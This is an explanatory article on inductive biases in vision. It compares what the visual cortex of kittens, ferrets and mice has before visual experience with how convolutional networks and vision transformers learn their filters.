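# Innate and Learned Structure in Vision: What the Visual Cortex Has Before Sight and What Neural Networks Must Learn

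## What an inductive bias is and where a visual system can hold one

Mammals and artificial neural networks both use edge detectors to analyse images, but they acquire them differently. In a kitten that has never seen, neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes) already respond to an edge at one angle and much less to the same edge at another. An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections with adjustable strengths, called weights, which are usually random at the start. Before training, the units in its first layer respond to patterns that look like static. Training on many images turns some of them into edge detectors much like the kitten's.

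The contrast lets researchers test by experiment how much of vision is in place before an animal uses its eyes and how much comes from what it sees. Wiesel (1981) recalled in *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment* that philosophers had discussed the role of visual experience since Descartes. Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel started experiments on the question in the early 1960s, soon after they began describing the cells of the adult cat's visual cortex. The lasting poor sight of children born with cataracts influenced the design of their experiments. The question matters to engineers partly because a network that starts with useful structure may need fewer training images.

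### Why every learner needs a bias

An inductive bias is anything, apart from the training data, that makes a learner favour some solutions over others. "Bias" here does not imply error or prejudice. Two learners can study the same examples and still give different answers for a new one because their inductive biases differ. *Engineering a less artificial intelligence* (2019) applies the term to both brains and machines, using it for the combined effect of network architecture, learning rule and other features on how well a learner generalises to new situations.

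A small example shows why a learner needs an inductive bias. There are 16 possible images of four pixels, each black or white. A teacher labels ten of them "cat" or "not cat", and a learner must guess the other six. There are $2^6 = 64$ ways to label those six, and any one of the unseen images is a cat in 32 of them. If all 64 are equally likely, a learner that favours some of them gains on those exactly what it loses on the others, so on average it scores the same as a coin toss.

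The general result, a "no free lunch" theorem, is that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible two-way classification problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) credits the theorem to Wolpert and to Schaffer, who proved it in the 1990s.

Learning works anyway because real problems are not drawn evenly from that collection. Nearly all possible labellings have no pattern, so the shortest description of one is about as long as the list of labels itself. Real images and their labels are far more compressible, which gives an advantage to a learner that prefers simple regularities. Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks have this preference even on kinds of data they were not designed for. They rearranged tables of data on advertising clicks and airline delays into images, fed these to networks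 designed for photographs, and proved that the networks would generalise, although the tables had no spatial structure. They also found that language models with random, untrained weights favoured simple number sequences. A randomly initialised network is thus a poor model of the philosophical blank slate, because it already favours some solutions even though it lacks edge detectors.

A hard bias rules some solutions out, while a soft bias allows every solution but penalises some more than others. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) illustrates a soft bias with a polynomial that has many terms and is fitted to data under a penalty such as $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$, where $w_j$ is the coefficient of the $j$-th power and $\gamma$ is greater than 1. The penalty is heavier for higher powers, so points on a straight line produce a straight line, but the curve can still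 bend to fit other data. In Wilson's tests, a 15th-order polynomial with this kind of penalty did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial, on small and large data sets.

Wilson concludes that hard restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. The evidence for this is strongest where a restriction is only roughly true of the world. Where it is exactly true, the soft versions Wilson cites often do about as well as the hard ones, which supports flexibility but is hardly a reason to avoid restrictions. Brains plausibly have both hard and soft restrictions. An axon that never reaches a distant patch of cortex imposes a hard limit, and a tendency for neighbouring cells to connect more often is a soft one.

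### Five places to put it

The most visible place for an inductive bias is the architecture, the set of units and the possible connections between them. The initial weights can also hold one. An engineer may draw them at random or set them to chosen filters, and their counterpart in an animal is the strength of its synapses before the first image arrives. A third place is the learning rule, which determines how each example changes the weights. Most artificial networks use gradient descent, which nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error. A rule that strengthens connections between cells active at the same time would lead the same architecture, with the same starting weights, to different final weights.

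A bias can also come from the objective, the quantity that learning is meant to improve. Training a network to name the object in a photograph favors discarding the object's position, whereas training it to fill in a missing part of the photograph favors keeping that information.

The definition of inductive bias excludes the data, but a bias can include whatever selects them. An infant that tends to look at faces collects a different set of images from one that looks at ceilings, and if that tendency was there before learning, it is part of the learner's bias. Engineers do something similar when they add shifted or mirrored copies of each photograph to the training set. The copies are data, but they reflect the engineer's decision that a mirrored cat is still a cat.

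### Edge detectors in the cortex

A neuron's receptive field is the region and pattern of the image to which it responds. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, defined it by region alone, as the part of the retina or visual field from which light can influence the cell's firing. Probing that region point by point reveals the pattern. Stephen Kuffler had found retinal cells with round fields, in which light at the centre excites the cell and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it, or the reverse. Such a cell responds less well to even illumination than to a spot that just fills the centre. Hubel (1981) noted in his Nobel lecture that the cell's response to a scene therefore barely changes when the sun goes behind a cloud, which helps to explain why black and white objects keep their appearance.

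Hubel and Wiesel recorded from anaesthetised cats while they projected spots, slits and edges onto a screen. Of 303 cortical cells they classed 233 as simple. A simple cell has separate excitatory and inhibitory regions. Light adds up within a region, the two kinds of region oppose each other, and a map of them predicts the response to other shapes. The same holds for retinal cells, but in the cortex the regions lie side by side with straight parallel borders, and so the angle of the stimulus matters. For many cells, a turn of more than 5 to 10 degrees greatly reduced the response or abolished it. (The count of 233 is a little soft. Hubel and Wiesel studied 117 of those cells mainly with moving stimuli, and they allowed that some might have shown complex properties on further study.)

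The standard mathematical model of a simple cell's field is the Gabor filter, a striped pattern that fades with distance from its centre:

$$g(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{x'^2+\gamma^2y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\left(\frac{2\pi x'}{\lambda}+\psi\right)$$

$$x'=x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta,\qquad y'=-x\sin\theta+y\cos\theta$$

Here $x$ and $y$ give the position relative to the centre of the field. The cosine makes the stripes and the exponential makes them fade. The wavelength $\lambda$ is the distance from one bright stripe to the next. The angle $\theta$ turns the whole pattern and gives the direction at right angles to the stripes, so $\theta=0$ means vertical stripes. The phase $\psi$ slides the stripes under the fading window. With $\psi=0$, a bright stripe sits in the middle between two dark ones, and the filter responds best to a thin bright bar. With $\psi$ at 90 degrees, one side is bright and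 the other dark, so the filter responds well to an edge. The spread $\sigma$ sets how quickly the pattern fades, and together with $\lambda$ it determines how many stripes are visible. An aspect ratio $\gamma$ below 1 stretches the field along its stripes. To get the model cell's response, one multiplies each pixel's brightness by the value of $g$ at that point and adds up the products.

The remaining 70 cells were complex. One of them responded to a narrow horizontal slit almost anywhere in a field three degrees across, but not to round spots of any size. No map of excitatory and inhibitory regions could predict these responses. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell receives input from several simple cells with the same preferred angle and slightly staggered positions, so that an edge excites at least one of them wherever it falls. They called the scheme tentative and warned against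 taking it literally. A common model gets the same effect from two Gabor filters with phases a quarter of a cycle apart. It squares their responses, adds them and takes the square root. The result depends on the angle of a grating but hardly on its exact position.

### From the cat's cortex to the convolutional network

Hubel and Wiesel also speculated that higher-order cells might combine complex cells to recognise a shape wherever it appeared, so the brain would not need a separate detector for every position on the retina. Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, built a computer model on this plan. The neocognitron alternates layers of S-cells, which detect patterns as simple cells do, with layers of C-cells, which tolerate shifts as complex cells do. It learned from repeated presentation of a set of unlabelled patterns. After training, each pattern activated only one C-cell in the last layer,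 and Fukushima reported that changing the pattern's position, or slightly changing its shape or size, did not affect the response. At the end of the 1980s, Yann LeCun and colleagues kept the stacked layers and repeated local filters but trained them on labelled examples using backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error. Their networks read handwritten digits, and the modern convolutional network descends from them.

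Convolution itself is a short piece of arithmetic. A filter is a small grid of weights. The network lays it over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds the products, moves the filter a step and repeats. In symbols, the output of filter $k$ at position $(i,j)$ is

$$y_k[i,j]=\sum_{a,b,c}w_k[a,b,c]\;x[si+a,\;sj+b,\;c]$$

where $x$ is the image, $a$ and $b$ run over the rows and columns of the filter, $c$ runs over the three colour channels, and the stride $s$ is the number of pixels per step.

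This formula imposes two restrictions. The sum covers only a small window, so each unit receives input from a small neighbourhood of the image, which is called locality. The weights $w_k$ do not depend on $i$ or $j$, so the network uses the same filter at every position, which is called weight sharing. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) expresses both restrictions by writing the output at pixel $n$ as $f(\Pi_n x)$, where $\Pi_n x$ is the patch of image around that pixel and $f$ is the same function at every pixel.

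Weight sharing gives a layer translation equivariance, $\phi(T_gx)=T_g\phi(x)$, which means that if $T_g$ shifts the image, the map of responses $\phi$ shifts by the same amount. Under invariance, the response stays the same after a shift. A network that classifies objects should have equivariance in its early layers and something close to invariance at the end. In practice, equivariance is approximate. With a stride of 2 it holds only for shifts by an even number of pixels, and it fails at the borders of the image.

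The first layer of ResNet, a widely used family of convolutional networks, illustrates the saving in weights. It has 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels and a stride of 2. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input values. With padding at the borders, the layer has 112 × 112 positions and 64 units at each, or 802,816 units in all. Each filter has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights. The table leaves out the one constant per unit or filter that networks usually add, which engineers also call a "bias".

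| First layer | Inputs to each unit | Separate sets of weights | Total weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (local, shared) | 147 | 64 | 9,408 |
| Locally connected (local, not shared) | 147 | 802,816 | 118,013,952 |
| Fully connected (neither) | 150,528 | 802,816 | 120,846,286,848 |

Locality cuts the number of weights by a factor of 1,024, and weight sharing cuts it by a further factor of 12,544. Mathematical theory is needed to determine to what extent having fewer weights reduces the number of training images required, because the ratio of the weights alone is not enough.

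Neither restriction specifies edges. Before training, the convolutional layer applies 64 meaningless patterns at every position. The cortex does not match the first row of the table. V1's connections are local, but each cell has its own synapses, and biologists know of no mechanism that copies a synaptic strength from one side of the visual field to the other. V1's wiring is therefore closer to that of the locally connected layer. If cells in different places have similar filters, either development must have built them alike or similar input must have shaped them alike.

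### What a vision transformer drops and keeps

Convolutional networks dominated computer vision until about 2020, when *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a design from language processing, to images. This vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and learns which patches should exchange information.

A 224 by 224 pixel image divides into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch is a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which the network multiplies by a learned matrix to get a vector called the patch embedding. In the Base version of the model, this vector also has 768 entries, so the matrix holds 589,824 weights. The network uses the same matrix for every patch. A separate matrix for each would take about 116 million weights. This step is equivalent to a convolution with 16 by 16 filters and a stride of 16.

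The network then adds a position embedding to each vector. This embedding is a learned list of numbers that marks the patch's place in the sequence. The lists are random at the start of training, so they distinguish patch 1 from patch 2 but do not indicate that patch 15 lies directly below patch 1.

After that comes attention. From each patch vector the network computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, using three more learned matrices that all patches share. Patch $i$ compares its query with the key of every patch $j$, and the weights

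$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

determine how much of each value $v_j$ flows into patch $i$, with $d$ the length of the query and key vectors. The network does this several times in parallel, then passes each patch through a small network of its own, again with shared weights, and repeats the cycle layer after layer. Opposite corners of the image can exchange information in the very first layer, which in a convolutional network takes many.

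The main body of the network therefore no longer has locality built in. Dosovitskiy and colleagues write that the model must learn all spatial relations between patches from scratch. They say they build in knowledge of the two-dimensional layout only when they cut the image into patches and when they adjust the position embeddings for images of a different size. As a result, the model needs more training images.

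Cutting an image into patches is a stronger assumption than it looks, because the 256 pixels of a patch enter the network together, while pixels on either side of a patch border can affect each other only through attention. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, removed the assumption by making every pixel its own patch. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose from 83.7% with 2 by 2 patches to 86.4% with single pixels. On the larger ImageNet collection, at reduced resolution, their largest model's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 76.9%. Good recognition evidently does not require locality in the architecture. However, the comparison is with very small patches, and single pixels require far more computation, because a full 224 by 224 image becomes a sequence of 50,176 items and the computation in attention grows with the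 square of that number.

Weight sharing is harder to give up. The transformer applies the same patch embedding and attention matrices everywhere, and when Nguyen and colleagues tried to remove both locality and weight sharing, they judged it not yet feasible. They call the sharing "location equivariance", while *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (2026) counts standard vision transformers among the networks with no explicit built-in symmetry. These descriptions are compatible because the transformer shares weights without guaranteeing the equivariance that sharing gives a convolutional layer. Shifting the image by exactly one patch moves the patch embeddings by one place, but the position embeddings stay where they were. Shifting it by three pixels changes which pixels fall in each patch.

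Engineers have since built architectures with both stronger and weaker inductive biases. *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites the Swin Transformer, which restores locality by confining attention to windows that shift between layers, and the MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with fully connected layers and assumes less about how patches should mix. Architecture alone does not determine how equivariant a trained network is. Wilson cites a finding that trained vision transformers can be more translation equivariant than trained convolutional networks. Convolutional networks lose some of their built-in equivariance through aliasing, the distortion caused by sampling an image too coarsely, and the transformers learn theirs from data.

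### Four meanings of "innate"

Arguments about which visual features are innate often conflate four claims that can each be true without the others: that a feature is present at birth, that it is present without visual experience, that genes specify it, and that experience cannot change it.

A kitten's eyes stay shut for roughly the first week of life, so a feature that first appears on the fifth day may have developed after birth without the animal seeing anything. However, some light passes through closed lids, and visual experience includes any activity that light from the outside world causes in the visual system, whether the eyes are open or shut. An experimenter who wants to exclude visual experience therefore has to do more than record before the eyes open.

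A feature that develops without visual experience may not be specified directly by genes. Before the retina can respond to images, bursts of activity called retinal waves spread across it, and these could adjust connections in the cortex much as images do later. Genes would then specify the waves and the rule by which synapses change, and the filters would develop from these. A feature that is present early is also not necessarily permanent. Covering one of a kitten's eyes during the first months severely weakens that eye's influence on cortical cells, even through connections that were working before the eye opened.

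The same distinctions apply to a network. An engineer can write Gabor filters into the first layer before training, then either freeze them or let training change them. In both cases the network has the filters before it receives its first image, but only freezing guarantees that it keeps them. From here on, "innate" means present without visual experience, whether genes or spontaneous activity produced the feature and whether or not experience can later change it.

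Innate structure can be machinery or content. Machinery shapes learning without representing anything in particular, such as a wiring pattern, a learning rule or an objective. Content is a representation of something, such as a detector for vertical edges or a template for faces. Nativists hold that the mind starts with a good deal of specific structure, while empiricists hold that it acquires most of its structure through general learning mechanisms. An empiricist can consistently accept a lot of innate machinery, so the two sides disagree mostly about content. Weight sharing is machinery because it makes a network process all positions in the same way but gives it no information about what will appear there.

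Some proposals fall in between. Ullman (2019), in *Using neuroscience to develop artificial intelligence*, argues that infants start with "proto concepts", simple signals that guide learning towards concepts they do not yet have. In a model Ullman describes, the innate part is a sensitivity to a particular pattern of image motion. The pattern is a reliable sign of a hand, so the system can use it to learn to recognise hands in still images. Hands handling objects then provide a signal for learning where another person is looking. The motion detector is innate content, but very little of it, and it is useful mainly for what it lets the infant learn next. The model shows that infants could learn this way, but only studies of infants can show whether they do. Finding an edge detector in a kitten that has never seen is not evidence either way.

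## Recordings from young animals before and after they see

To find the angle a neuron prefers, researchers show the animal striped patterns (gratings) at many angles and measure how strongly the neuron responds to each. The older method uses a fine electrode to pick up the brief voltage pulses, or spikes, that the neuron sends to other neurons. The electrode records the exact time of each spike and works at any depth, but it samples few cells. A newer method, calcium imaging, samples hundreds. Calcium enters a neuron when it fires, so researchers load the cells with a dye or protein that glows in the presence of calcium and film the cortex through a window in the skull. A camera shows patches of activity across several millimetres, and a two-photon microscope distinguishes single cells. The glow lags behind the spikes and most recordings cover only the upper layers, but researchers can record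 from the same patch of cortex day after day.

An orientation selectivity index reduces a cell's responses to one number between 0 and 1. A common version is

$$\text{OSI}=\frac{\left|\sum_k r_k\,e^{2i\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k r_k}$$

where $r_k$ is the average response to a grating at angle $\theta_k$. Each response becomes an arrow of length $r_k$ pointing at twice the grating's angle, and the index is the length of the arrows' sum divided by their total length. The angle is doubled because a grating turned by 180 degrees is the same grating. Suppose a cell fires 10 spikes per second to a vertical grating, 2 to a horizontal one and 4 to each diagonal. After doubling, the two diagonal arrows point in opposite directions and cancel. The vertical and horizontal arrows also oppose each other, which leaves 10 − 2 = 8. The total is 20, so the index is 0.4. For scale, Griswold and Van Hooser (2025),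 in *Premature vision drives aberrant development of response properties in primary visual cortex*, measured an average of 0.42 in two-month-old ferrets with normal vision. A direction selectivity index works the same way with $\theta_k$ in place of $2\theta_k$, over the full circle of directions of motion.

Some laboratories instead take the difference between the responses to the best orientation and the one at right angles to it, and divide it by the sum of the two responses. This gives 8/12, or 0.67, for the same cell, so indices from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula. Noise also raises the index, because a cell with no preference will rarely give exactly equal averages over a few trials.

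### What V1 can do when the eyes open

Macaque monkeys are born with open eyes, while kittens open theirs about a week after birth, mice after 11 to 14 days, and ferrets after 30 to 35 days. Much of the evidence comes from ferrets because physiologists have weeks to record from a working cortex that has never received a sharp image. In all four species, V1 cells already respond most strongly to lines at particular angles when the eyes open. Roy, Christie and colleagues (2018) review the evidence for cats, ferrets and macaques in *Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence on the development of direction selectivity* and call this selectivity substantial in cats and ferrets.

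The mouse visual cortex is far from mature at eye opening, though. Tohmi and Cang (2022), in *Rapid development of motion-streak coding in the mouse visual cortex*, imaged mice from the day their eyes opened. In the first two days, 40 to 50% of the active cells responded too inconsistently to pass a statistical test of reliability, compared with about 10% after four weeks. They then measured tuning width, which is how far a stimulus must be rotated from a cell's preferred angle to halve the response. In the first four days, 68% of the V1 cells with a clear tuning curve had widths above 40 degrees, and 15% had widths below 30 degrees. After four weeks, 54% had widths below 30 degrees. This comparison makes the young mice's tuning look more mature than it was, because it excludes cells without a clear curve.

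In ferrets, excitatory neurons, which make up most of the cortex and activate the cells they contact, are robustly selective for orientation before the eyes open, but inhibitory neurons, which quieten the cells they contact, are not. Chang and Fitzpatrick (2022), in *Development of visual response selectivity in cortical GABAergic interneurons*, found that nearly all inhibitory cells responded to gratings at eye opening, but with an average orientation index of only 0.22. After four to seven days of vision, the index averaged 0.54, and the share of cells with significant tuning had risen from 24% to 81%. They also used a computer to guess which of 16 gratings an animal was looking at from the activity of 40 inhibitory cells. It was right 14% of the time at eye opening (chance is 6%) and 58% of the time a few days later.

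In cats, ferrets and monkeys, neighbouring cells prefer similar angles, and the preferred angle changes gradually across the cortical surface, forming an orientation map. Mice lack this map, and cells that prefer different angles are mixed together. In ferrets, excitatory cells already form a rough map before the eyes open, but Chang and Fitzpatrick found no map among inhibitory cells until after some days of vision.

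Adult V1 cells also show two kinds of suppression. In cross-orientation suppression, a second grating laid across the preferred one weakens the cell's response. In surround suppression, the cell responds less to a grating that extends beyond its receptive field than to one that just fills it. Inhibitory cells that respond to every angle could in principle cause cross-orientation suppression in a very young animal, because any added grating would activate them. Chang and Fitzpatrick showed the animals only one grating at a time, so we can't tell from their data whether this happens.

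### Darkness and sewn eyelids

Akerman, Smyth and Thompson, in *Visual experience before eye-opening and the development of the retinogeniculate pathway*, showed ferrets natural-looking images through their unopened eyelids and recorded strong responses in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the retina and V1. Keeping ferrets in the dark before the normal time of eye opening made many relay cells respond to both the bright and the dark phases of a grating.

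Dark rearing also tests whether the cortex needs such dim, blurred images to develop orientation selectivity. Roy and colleagues report that ferrets kept in darkness from before the age when light through the lids can drive the cortex still develop V1 cells selective for orientation. This is the best evidence that orientation selectivity is innate in the sense used here.

Other experimenters sew the lids shut at about the natural age of eye opening, which removes sharp images but lets diffuse light through. *A Critical Look at Critical Periods* (Gorzek and Trachtenberg, 2025) reports that orientation tuning in dark-reared ferrets improves with age but stops short of adult levels, while in lid-sutured ferrets it fails to mature. A plausible reason is that the cortex still receives orderly spontaneous activity in the dark, and light through a sutured lid adds strong activity that contains little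 information about edges. Lid suture is a poor substitute for the absence of vision, because a property that fails to develop behind sewn lids might have developed in the dark.

The damage is uneven across the six layers of the cortex. Input from the relay arrives mainly in layer 4, which passes it up to layers 2 and 3. Recordings at different depths in sutured ferrets indicated that the quality of early vision determined tuning in layers 2 and 3 but not in layer 4. Gorzek and Trachtenberg note that orientation selectivity in mice keeps improving in complete darkness. They report the same for kittens' responses to the eye on the opposite side of the head, although some studies found that fully adult tuning required vision.

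The age at which an animal is recorded matters as much as the method. In kittens with both lids sewn shut, responses to the opposite eye strengthen normally for about a week after the natural age of eye opening. If the deprivation continues, they fall back to roughly their level at that age. The review *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* describes the maps of dark-reared animals as rudimentary and weakly tuned, and reports that degraded visual input makes them even less precise. The cortex builds selectivity without vision but loses much of it if the deprivation goes on. A researcher who recorded from deprived kittens at two weeks of age could therefore conclude that vision is unnecessary, while one who waited two months could conclude that it is essential.

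### Direction selectivity in ferrets

Most V1 cells in adult cats and ferrets are also direction selective. A cell that prefers vertical edges may fire strongly when an edge moves to the right and hardly at all when it moves to the left. *Synaptic and intrinsic mechanisms underlying development of cortical direction selectivity* describes the standard model, which explains this by differences in how long signals from neighbouring points take to reach the cell. For example, signals from points A, B and C might take 30, 20 and 10 milliseconds. If an edge crosses A, then B, then C at intervals of 10 milliseconds, the signals all arrive at 30 milliseconds and together make the cell fire. If the edge moves the other way, they arrive at 10, 30 and 50 milliseconds, too spread out to have much effect.

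When a ferret's eyes open, its V1 cells have strong orientation selectivity but only very weak direction selectivity. Direction selectivity grows over the next two weeks, but not in darkness. Ferrets kept in the dark for about two weeks after the normal time of eye opening still did not develop it after two or three more weeks in ordinary light, while ferrets that left the dark at 35 days old developed it normally. Macaques have orientation selectivity at birth and reach adult levels of direction selectivity over about four weeks, but Roy and colleagues knew of no experiment on whether monkeys need vision to develop direction selectivity.

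A few hours of visual experience can be enough to make cells in a ferret's visual cortex prefer one direction of motion. In one experiment that Roy and colleagues review, researchers showed anaesthetised ferrets a grating moving back and forth for three to six hours while imaging their cells with a two-photon microscope. Cells that had responded to both directions came to prefer one. A flashing grating with the same stripes did not have this effect.

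This result led to a dispute about what experience does. It may be permissive, meaning that it is needed to bring out preferences the cells were already set to develop, much as a chemical bath brings out the picture already on photographic film. Or it may be instructive, meaning that what the animal sees determines what its cells come to prefer.

The results with the back-and-forth grating support the permissive view, because the grating contained equal amounts of both directions and so could not have determined which one a cell came to prefer. Before training, small groups of neighbouring cells had slight biases that predicted their later preferences. Dark-reared ferrets have the same biases. In a further experiment, the grating moved in only one direction. Cells in areas biased towards that direction became strongly selective, cells in areas with the opposite bias barely changed, and cells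 in between shifted slightly towards the trained direction. Training with slow or fast gratings did not change the speeds that cells preferred. The strongest evidence came from an experiment in which researchers made the cortical cells themselves sensitive to light and used unpatterned light to activate them for a few hours. The cells still became direction-selective, though unpatterned activity could hardly have specified their preferred directions.

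These results don't rule out learning from the stimulus. Roy and colleagues built a model cell in which inputs that fire just before the cell grow stronger and inputs that fire just after it grow weaker. With inhibition that increased during training, a back-and-forth stimulus exaggerated the model cell's initial bias, as in the ferrets. But the same rule also strengthens inputs whose delays match the speed of the training stimulus, and the real cells did not come to prefer that speed. A stronger objection is that most of the ferrets had already been seeing for a day or more when training began, and six hours of training may be too short to overturn a bias.

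In *An early phase of instructive plasticity before the typical onset of sensory experience*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2020) showed ferrets a stimulus they would not see in nature. They divided the movement of a grating into eight steps and repeated the steps in a scrambled order, such as 8, 3, 6, 2, 7, 4, 1, 5, for six hours. If experience only permits direction selectivity to develop, this should produce ordinary direction selectivity or nothing. If experience is instructive, meaning that it determines which motion cells prefer, they should come to prefer the scrambled sequence.

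The outcome depended on the animal's maturity. In all four ferrets with no previous visual experience, some of whose eyelids the experimenters had opened early, cells became more selective for the scrambled sequence, and in three of them direction selectivity did not increase. Of eight ferrets that had been seeing for one to ten days, six showed no increase in selectivity for the scrambled sequence, while seven gained direction selectivity although they had been shown no smooth motion. One older ferret, 20 days after eye opening, lost a little of both kinds of selectivity.

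The experiment used only thirteen animals, and the youngest ferrets differed from the others in both age and experience, so either could have ended the instructive phase. Still, it shifts the question from whether experience instructs the cortex to when it does. It also weakens the inference from earlier studies that a cell's slight initial bias determines its later preference. Those biases were present without vision and predicted later preferences, but a cortex in that early state could still acquire quite different ones.

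### Matching the two eyes

Many V1 cells respond to both eyes, and in adults they prefer edges at nearly the same angle through each. Jeremy Chang, David Whitney and David Fitzpatrick showed in 2020 that ferrets need visual experience to develop this match. Before the eyes open, an excitatory cell may prefer a vertical edge through the left eye and a diagonal one through the right. The two preferences match better after the animal has used its eyes, according to the National Eye Institute's summary of the work, *Early visual experience drives precise alignment of cortical networks critical for binocular vision* (2020). In *A model for the development of binocular congruence in primary visual cortex*, Somaratna and Freeman (2022) describe the two preferences as uncorrelated before eye opening. If so, they would differ by 45 degrees on average, like two edge angles chosen at random.

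Vision is well suited to matching a cell's preferred angle through the two eyes. Growth or spontaneous activity can organize each eye's connections separately, but only an edge in the outside world stimulates both eyes at the same angle at the same moment. In Somaratna and Freeman's model, waves of activity drift across each retina and give a cortical cell a different preferred angle through each eye. When the eyes open, signals for light from one eye and for dark from the other cancel in the same cell. The synapses then change to reduce this cancellation, strengthening one eye's inputs and weakening the other's.

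Gorzek and Trachtenberg describe a less orderly process in mice. At eye opening, V1 cells respond almost entirely to the eye on the opposite side of the head, and these responses develop largely without vision. Responses to the eye on the same side develop later and require vision. Some cells that responded to one eye gain input from the other and become binocular, while poorly matched binocular cells lose one of their inputs. Over the following weeks, the cortex replaces much of its first set of binocular cells instead of just correcting them.

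Hubel and Wiesel found that closing one of a kitten's eyes in the first week after eye opening hardly changed the balance between responses to the two eyes. Researchers have usually inferred that vision has little influence in that week. Gorzek and Trachtenberg disagree because, in young animals, closing the opposite-side eye also holds back responses to the open eye, so the balance changes little even though development is disrupted.

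### The first responses are strong but unreliable

Averaging over trials can hide how much a cell's response varies. A cell that fires 10 spikes on half the trials and none on the others has the same average as one that fires 5 every time. Most early studies reported averages and described the tuning of young ferrets as weak. Trägenap, Whitney and colleagues looked at single trials and described it differently in *The nature-nurture transform underlying the emergence of reliable cortical representations* (2022; journal version in *Nature Neuroscience*, 2025).

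Researchers imaged ferret V1 from three days before eye opening to a week after it, opening the lids early in the youngest animals. Each ferret watched moving gratings in 16 directions for several seconds at a time. Even before natural eye opening, a grating produced activity about as strong and as patchy as in experienced animals. However, the same grating activated different patches each time it appeared. The pattern also drifted during a single presentation, so activity after one second predicted activity after three seconds less well than in older animals. Four days after eye opening, the patterns repeated closely from trial to trial. Two-photon imaging of single cells in five animals gave the same result.

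The early patterns were also more varied as a set. To measure this, Trägenap and colleagues found the independent patterns that together make up all the responses and calculated how evenly the variation is spread over them, with a quantity called the participation ratio:

$$D=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation along the $i$-th pattern. If five patterns share the variation equally, $D$ is 5, and if one accounts for nearly all of it, $D$ is close to 1. In experienced ferrets, most of the variation fell along two patterns, as expected, since an orientation is a position on a circle and a circle fits in a plane. The responses to different angles formed a neat ring in the plane of those two patterns. In ferrets that had not yet seen, the variation was spread across many more patterns and there was no clear ring.

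The cortex is also active without any stimulus, in patches of similar size. Trägenap and colleagues compared this spontaneous activity with visual responses on the same days. Before the eyes opened, the two resembled each other only loosely, though more than expected by chance. After some days of vision, the resemblance had grown several-fold. The first images thus produce activity that is largely new to the cortex, and experience makes visual responses more like the spontaneous patterns.

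To see whether age alone could account for these changes, the researchers sewed shut both eyes of three ferrets for a week from the normal time of eye opening. None of the measures matured as in normal animals, so growing older is not enough. However, only two normally reared ferrets of the same age served as controls, and, as described above, diffuse light through sewn lids harms ferret orientation tuning more than darkness does. A dark-reared group would be needed to separate that harm from the effect of lacking normal images.

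Their explanation concerns two kinds of input. A cell in layers 2 and 3 receives feedforward input from the eyes by way of layer 4, and recurrent input from other cells in its own layers. The model is a network of units, each standing for a local group of cells, with random recurrent connections. If $h$ is the feedforward input and $M$ the matrix of recurrent connections, the activity $r$ settles where

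$$r=Mr+h,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=(I-M)^{-1}h$$

Some patterns of activity reinforce themselves because their cells excite one another. If $M$ scales a pattern by $\lambda$, the network multiplies input in that pattern by $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is 10 for $\lambda=0.9$ and 1 for $\lambda=0$.

Suppose a network amplifies one pattern tenfold and leaves a second at its original strength, and its input contains noise of size 1 along both. The output noise is then 10 along the first pattern and 1 along the second, or about 10 in all. A visual input of strength 5 along the first pattern produces a response of 50, five times the noise. The same input along the second pattern produces a response of 5, half the noise, so the response differs from trial to trial. Experience can therefore make cortical responses more reliable without reducing the noise, by shifting the feedforward input towards the patterns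 that the recurrent connections amplify. Trägenap and colleagues call this feedforward-recurrent alignment.

As the model predicted, trials in experienced ferrets on which the response looked more like spontaneous activity were also more stable. For example, one trial had an alignment with spontaneous activity of 0.06 and a stability of 0.63, while another had an alignment of 0.18 and a stability of 0.90. This is only a correlation. The model also does not specify whether the feedforward connections change, the recurrent ones, or both.

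Augusto Lempel, Trägenap and colleagues addressed that gap in *Neuron* in 2025 by also recording from layer 4. In the adult, layer 4 cells that respond to one angle feed patches in the layers above that respond to the same angle and excite one another. According to the abstract and press text in Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Learns to See*, this match was missing in ferrets without visual experience. Layer 4 cells that responded to horizontal lines could be active together with patches for vertical ones. Part of the problem was that layer 4 itself distinguished angles poorly, which improved with experience. A computer model indicated that misalignment between layer 4 input and the recurrent connections also mattered, so better input alone was not enough. The model predicted how tuning in the upper layers would change during a long stimulus, and recordings from inside single cells confirmed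 this.

In *Differential development of L4 and L2/3 V1 maps by eye-opening*, Nguyen, Lempel and colleagues (2025) found that layer 4 was less selective for orientation than the layers above it at eye opening, and that its activity did not match theirs across the cortical surface. The upper layers may therefore form their first patches without following a pattern set by layer 4. This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Hubel and Wiesel's scheme, in which each stage inherits its selectivity from the one before, or with Gorzek and Trachtenberg's view that layer 4 tuning is established without vision. The finding could still fit their view if layer 4 is merely immature at eye opening and its tuning would also improve in animals deprived of vision.

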